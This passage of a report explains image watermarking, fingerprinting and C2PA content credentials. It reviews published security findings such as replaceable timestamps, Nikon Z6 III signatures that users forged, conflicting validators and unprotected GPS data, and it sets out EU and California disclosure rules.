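**Forgery.** An attacker may instead want to link a false picture to a respectable record. Watermarks can be copied from one picture to another, and Young and colleagues rate them as weak against forgery and fingerprints as resistant. In the benchmark, only the older fingerprints proved resistant. With faint changes, the researchers made 87% of unrelated images match a chosen target under one neural fingerprint and 60% under another. For PDQ, even much stronger changes succeeded only 6% of the time. The neural methods that were best at finding altered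 copies were also the easiest to fool, because they respond smoothly to small changes in the pixels.

**False matches.** Both methods can also go wrong without an attacker. For fingerprints the risk grows with the size of the registry. If p is the chance that an unrelated stored item matches a picture, and the registry holds N items, then

expected false matches per search = p × N

If p were one in a million and the registry held 100 million items, each search for a picture that isn't in it would return 100 false matches on average. To keep the chance of any false match below 1% in a registry of ten million, p must be no more than about one in a billion. Kazempourradi and colleagues could not measure rates that low with about 99,000 stored images. A stricter threshold reduces false matches but also makes the software miss more altered copies.

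Near-duplicates make matching even harder. The benchmark used product photographs, and sellers often put the same artwork on many products. When the researchers counted these variants as separate items, the thresholds needed to exclude them cut detection to 24% or less for every method in that comparison. Before choosing a fingerprint, a registry's operators have to decide whether to match the same design or the same file.

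A watermark with a long identifier avoids most of this problem if the software checks the identifier against the registry. TrustMark's detector reported a valid mark at least once on between 5.9% and 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the variant, because its error correction turns some random patterns into valid codes. But its identifier is 61 bits long, so there are about 2.3 quintillion possible values. If 100 million were in use, a random identifier would match a real record about once in 23 billion attempts.

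Shorter identifiers lose that advantage. AudioSeal's 16 bits allow only 65,536 values, too few to give each recording in a large archive its own. Accepting near matches also weakens the protection. If a reader compares n decoded bits with one known identifier and accepts k or more agreements, the chance that random bits pass is

P = [C(n,k) + C(n,k+1) + … + C(n,n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of n. For 100 bits and a threshold of 74, P is about 8 in 10 million. That is safe for checking one expected identifier, but comparing the bits with all 100 million would produce about 80 false matches, since the multiplication by N applies here too.

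### When the two layers mislead or disagree

Young and colleagues also describe "reversal" attacks, which make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. In one of their hypothetical examples, an attacker uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph. The tool accurately records that AI edited part of the picture and adds its watermark. A checker that reads only the watermark may then label the whole photograph AI-generated, which the attacker can use to discredit it. They propose recovering the full manifest and showing viewers the original thumbnail and the region that changed. Meta accidentally caused the same confusion with its "Made with AI" label.

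In the opposite attack, an attacker removes both signals from a synthetic picture and uses a stolen certificate to sign it as a camera photograph. With the watermark gone, the defence depends on revoking the certificate in time.

An attacker may also leave the watermark in place and attach a manifest that contradicts it. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* with 500 pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. They watermarked every picture as AI-generated, then signed one copy with a manifest that disclosed the AI origin and another with a manifest that described only a human edit. They also compressed, cropped or simulated a screenshot of further copies before signing them with the misleading manifest. Unsigned and unmarked versions for comparison brought the total to 3,500 test cases.

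Every misleading manifest passed the cryptographic checks, and the watermark remained detectable in every marked picture. The researchers submitted one of the pictures to Content Credentials Verify, a public checking site. The site identified it as AI-generated when it carried the honest manifest, but displayed it as human-edited, with no mention of AI, when it carried the misleading one. The researchers had signed the manifests with their own research certificate, so the manifests were valid but not trusted in C2PA's terms, and the site warned that it didn't recognise the certificate's issuer.

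The proposed fix is to read both layers and flag any file whose watermark indicates AI but whose manifest doesn't. This classified all 3,500 cases correctly. The perfect score is weak evidence of performance elsewhere, because the team chose the watermark, ran the detector and knew what to look for, and the processing was mild. A weaker watermark might disappear and leave only the false manifest.

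The rule would also produce false alarms, because it accepts only the value for pictures made entirely by a generative model. If a photographer retouches a real picture with an AI tool that watermarks its output, her manifest may correctly use the separate value for edited pictures, and the rule would still flag the picture as a fake. Checking both layers is worthwhile, but a disagreement between them should prompt a closer look rather than an automatic verdict.

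### What the law asks for

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can detect that AI made or altered it, but it does not require both layers. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, though Kazempourradi and colleagues point out that the Act names no technique and sets no threshold. A manifest alone would probably not count as robust, because platforms remove it so easily. An EU code of practice on how to comply was still in development when Young and colleagues published their study in January 2026. Lawmakers postponed the marking duty to 2 December 2026 for systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026.

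California's AI Transparency Act goes further on removal by requiring hidden disclosures in AI-generated media to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where technically feasible. Young and colleagues consider this standard unachievable against skilled attackers. From January 2027, the Act also requires large platforms to detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard and to show users what it indicates about whether a file came from AI or a camera. Platforms must keep the data in the file where feasible.

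## Security tests of signatures, validators and cameras

Once California's rule for platforms takes effect, many more people will see files' provenance data, including data that is wrong. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough outside test of C2PA so far in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*. They concluded that C2PA met none of the security goals they examined, and they advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

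Nine of the 11 authors work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. The other two are Neal Krawetz, who runs the computer-forensics company Hacker Factor, and Edward Zieglar, who works at the US National Security Agency. The team studied version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators and version 0.1 of the conformance programme. They also built the first formal model of C2PA's core protocols, a mathematical description of the messages that a claim generator, a time authority and a validator exchange. Software can search such a model for outcomes an attacker could cause, including some a human tester might never think to test for.

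Krawetz has a system that rivals C2PA, called SEAL (Secure Evidence Attribution Label). He has been evaluating C2PA since 2021 and published a long list of its flaws in June 2025. Melcher System's *Securing the Visual Record* describes SEAL as free and based on DNS, the internet's directory of domain names, so a signer doesn't need a commercial certificate authority. It also repeats a claim that SEAL is tamper-proof, but no signature can prevent tampering, because anyone with a copy of a file can change it. Krawetz's competing interest is a reason to read the study's sweeping verdicts with care. The individual findings are easier to trust, because the team ran real files through public validators and others can repeat the tests.

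### The five security goals

Golaszewski and colleagues found only two security promises in C2PA's specification and added three that they consider essential for any provenance system.

| Goal | What it requires | Who set it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | Validators detect tampering with the credential | C2PA |
| Weak file integrity | Validators detect changes to the file outside the exclusion range | C2PA |
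| Timestamp agreement | The claim generator and the validator agree on the timestamp | The study's authors |
| Validator consistency | Validators using the same version and trust lists agree on whether a claim is valid | The study's authors |
| Strong file integrity | Validators detect a change to any part of the file, including ordinary metadata | The study's authors |

C2PA never promised the last three, although most people who see a "valid" mark would probably assume all of them.

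Within two months, the team judged C2PA more harshly on the first goal. In a February talk with the same title as the study, Golaszewski and Krawetz (2026) still credited C2PA with making assertions tamper-evident, but by April the team had concluded that it failed at this too. The difference seems to depend on whether the attacker has a signing key. Someone with a compromised key can forge a whole manifest, and a validator that never checks for revoked certificates will accept it. Without such a key, an attacker still can't alter a signed claim undetected. In its security guidance, C2PA assumes that attackers don't start out with signing keys, though they may try to gain access to them.

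### Timestamps that anyone can replace

A trusted timestamp refers to the claim signature, but the signed claim contains no reference to the timestamp, so the claim signature still verifies if someone replaces the timestamp.

In the formal model, claim generators and validators always agreed on the assertions but could end up with different timestamps for the same claim. Golaszewski and colleagues then changed the timestamp on a real image, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify site displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original. They also found that validators may accept conflicting timestamps as valid.

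An honest time-stamping authority won't backdate a timestamp, so replacing one can make a picture look newer than it is but not older. An attacker could still pass off last month's photograph as today's news, and two copies of one file with different dates could cast doubt on a genuine picture in court.

C2PA keeps the timestamp outside the claim so that someone can add it later, since a camera may be offline when it signs. In slides from August 2024, C2PA (2024) listed "improved timestamping" and stricter validation rules among the changes planned for version 2.1, but the study found the gap in 2.2. Golaszewski and colleagues propose putting evidence of the time into signed assertions, where nobody could replace it without invalidating the claim signature.

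### The Nikon Z6 III and its revoked certificates

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera in a firmware update on 27 August 2025. Within about a week, photographer Adam Horshack had found a way around it. According to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, the camera's multiple-exposure function would combine a picture from another camera with a blank frame and sign the result as its own. Horshack didn't have to break any cryptography, and he later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner.

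Nikon suspended the service and told users that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. It had to invalidate them all because the flaw had existed from the first day, so no cutoff date could separate reliable signatures from unreliable ones. As a result, honest photographers also lost the proof attached to their genuine pictures.

Revocation had little effect on what viewers saw. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported that the available checking tools could look up whether a certificate had been revoked but didn't by default. Horshack's forgeries passed with the default settings and failed when he forced the check. Nikon also couldn't stop every camera from signing, because a Z6 III kept its certificate until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud service.

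The problem persisted into 2026. Golaszewski and colleagues, who date the revocation to November 2025, tested one of Horshack's AI images with two validators from C2PA's list of conforming products. Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid, and Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

C2PA made certificate revocation checks optional to protect privacy. The usual method, the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), sends a query about a certificate to the authority that issued it. The authority could then learn who is looking at pictures from a given signer. The Pixel 10 uses each certificate only once, so a query would identify a single photograph.

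To avoid this, C2PA recommends that the claim generator fetch the certificate's status when it signs and store that status in the manifest. This protects viewers, but the stored status can't show a later revocation. Nikon's certificates were still valid when Horshack's camera used them. C2PA also allows someone to add a newer status to the manifest afterwards, but a forger has no reason to do so.

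Golaszewski and colleagues would require validators to check whether a certificate has been revoked, and would let them use certificate revocation lists, which C2PA forbids. A validator downloads the whole list of revoked certificates and searches it locally, so the certificate authority doesn't learn which certificate it is checking. This seems better than C2PA's approach because it keeps most of the privacy C2PA wants and lets a company that discovers a bad camera warn people who view the camera's pictures.

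Mandatory checks would still need a rule about dates. C2PA's guidance says that a manifest can remain valid indefinitely even if the authority later revokes its certificate, and that revocation can be limited to signatures made at certain times. This makes sense when someone steals a key on a known day, because earlier pictures remain trustworthy. After a flaw like Nikon's, the revocation has to cover all signatures from the first certificate onward.

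### Validators that contradict each other

Golaszewski and colleagues found that widely used validators could disagree about whether the same file was valid, as with the two verdicts on the Nikon image, and could give conflicting information about whether AI had made the file.

They trace the disagreements partly to the specification. Under version 2.2, a claim didn't include the version it followed, validators could ignore malformed fields, and the rules for finding the active manifest were unclear. Many important features were optional, so two developers could both follow the specification and build tools that behaved differently. Version 2.3 removed one of these causes by allowing a manifest to specify which version it follows.

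The conformance programme didn't catch the differences. According to the paper, certification relies largely on what companies report about their own products, nobody examines the source code or tests whether the product works as required, and there are no security requirements for validators. C2PA's published security requirements apply only to products that create credentials, so the criticism holds for validators. An independent laboratory could address much of it by running every certified validator on the same set of difficult files.

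### Unprotected parts of the file

The exclusion range was meant for bytes that have to change after signing, but Google's Pixel 10 Pro also puts a photograph's GPS coordinates there. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the coordinates in a Pixel photograph, and the signature still verified. Proofmode Verify, a conforming validator, displayed the false location without detecting the change.

This makes C2PA's guarantee of weak file integrity less useful but doesn't break it, since the guarantee never covered excluded bytes. A location can matter more than anything in the picture, and a viewer who sees it beside a valid credential can't tell that the signature doesn't protect it.

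The coordinates are left unprotected, again for privacy. If the signature covered them, a photographer who deleted them before publishing would break the credential. Golaszewski and colleagues suggest using additional signatures for such deletions, so that a person could remove the location but not secretly replace it. Until C2PA adopts something like this, validators could at least label unprotected data as such.

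Banning exclusions altogether would not work because some file formats need them, as the security researcher Buchanan (2026) points out in *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*. A PNG image, for example, contains checksums that software has to correct after it inserts the manifest, so the signature cannot cover them. Buchanan also showed in October 2026 that a dishonest signer could abuse exclusions to alter a picture after a time authority had timestamped it. He found no checking tool that reported a problem. He proposes specifying which bytes each file format may exclude and requiring validators to reject any other exclusions.

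### Credentials that stopped working within a year

In January 2025, Golaszewski and colleagues successfully validated an image from the Arizona Secretary of State's C2PA pilot programme. A year later, the unchanged file failed validation in both the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify site and Adobe's Inspect tool. The researchers attribute failures of this kind partly to expired certificates.

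A year is too short for official records. US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months, and the study cites periods of two years for political advertisements and 25 months for some financial records. An election office could follow those rules and still have a picture whose credential no longer validates when a court asks for it.

A trusted timestamp added in time can keep a credential valid, but C2PA doesn't require one. C2PA also describes how to combine timestamps with stored certificate status to meet a European standard for long-term signatures. An archive that wants to rely on credentials should therefore check each file when it arrives and add any missing timestamp or certificate status while that is still possible.

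### What C2PA has changed since

C2PA does not appear to have published a reply to the study. Its closest response is a September 2025 paper answering earlier critics, in which it defended its reliance on established technology and noted that a poor implementation can fail even if the specification is sound. Golaszewski and colleagues accept that the underlying cryptography is well tested, but they criticise how C2PA combined the components.

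C2PA says openly that it does not protect against deleted manifests or false records. Its guidance warns that an attacker could feed false data to a camera's processor so that the camera signs a fake, which is close to what happened to Nikon. According to the study, promotional material and public statements by C2PA's supporters sometimes promise more protection than this.

They report that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro include several of the changes they suggested. One of their criticisms concerned Google's first implementation for the Pixel 10, which complied with the specification but left important photographic metadata out of the signed claim.

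They were less satisfied with version 2.4, published in April 2026, which they thought addressed none of their remaining concerns. In October, Buchanan found that the 2.4 text still allowed exclusions, which supports their view on that point. His attack worked that month on tools that anyone could use.

### Trusting the sensor instead

A better validator can't help if the camera signs false content. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (August 2026) showed that he could make Google's Pixel Camera app, which holds C2PA's highest assurance level, sign images and video it had never captured. He said the relevant parties had known about the problem for at least 90 days. After he published, Google removed the "captured with a camera" label from one of his forged YouTube videos.

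Apple took a different approach with Reference Image, a camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro. Apple (2026) argues that systems based on C2PA attach their records after capture, so a failure anywhere in the editing chain can mislead a viewer who has no way to detect it. TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026) explains that the camera sensor restarts in a special mode and itself signs the pixel data immediately after capture.

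The result is a "digital negative", which isn't yet a finished photograph. According to extracts from Apple's design published in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026), the phone uploads the negative to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers if the photographer wants a reference image. Software there turns the sensor data into a viewable picture, which Apple's signing service then signs. Apple says outside experts can inspect the software to confirm that it doesn't alter the scene.

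An ordinary C2PA timestamp gives only the latest time a photograph could have been taken, but Apple's system also gives the earliest. The phone collects a timestamp from Apple's server every 15 minutes on average and keeps the most recent one. It requests another after taking a picture, and both timestamps are signed together with the sensor data.

Apple objects on privacy grounds that other systems can tie a picture to a particular device or person. That is less true of C2PA since version 2.0, which dropped names from the core standard. Apple's finished pictures carry the company's own signature, so they don't publicly identify the photographer or reveal that two pictures came from the same sensor. However, Schneier (2026) writes in *Apple's Verified Photography System* that the system can verify that several images came from one iPhone. Apple can presumably make that connection internally,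 because it can revoke all the photographs from one sensor. The anonymity therefore depends on Apple's cloud, one of the developer objections that InfoQ reported.

Developers also pointed out that someone could photograph a fake image on a screen, a problem Apple's design shares with C2PA cameras. In August, before Apple released its design, Buchanan had predicted that stronger protection inside the phone might push forgers towards this method. A depth check like Sony's can make a flat display easier to spot. Apple can also revoke an individual photograph, but only after somebody has recognised it as a fake.
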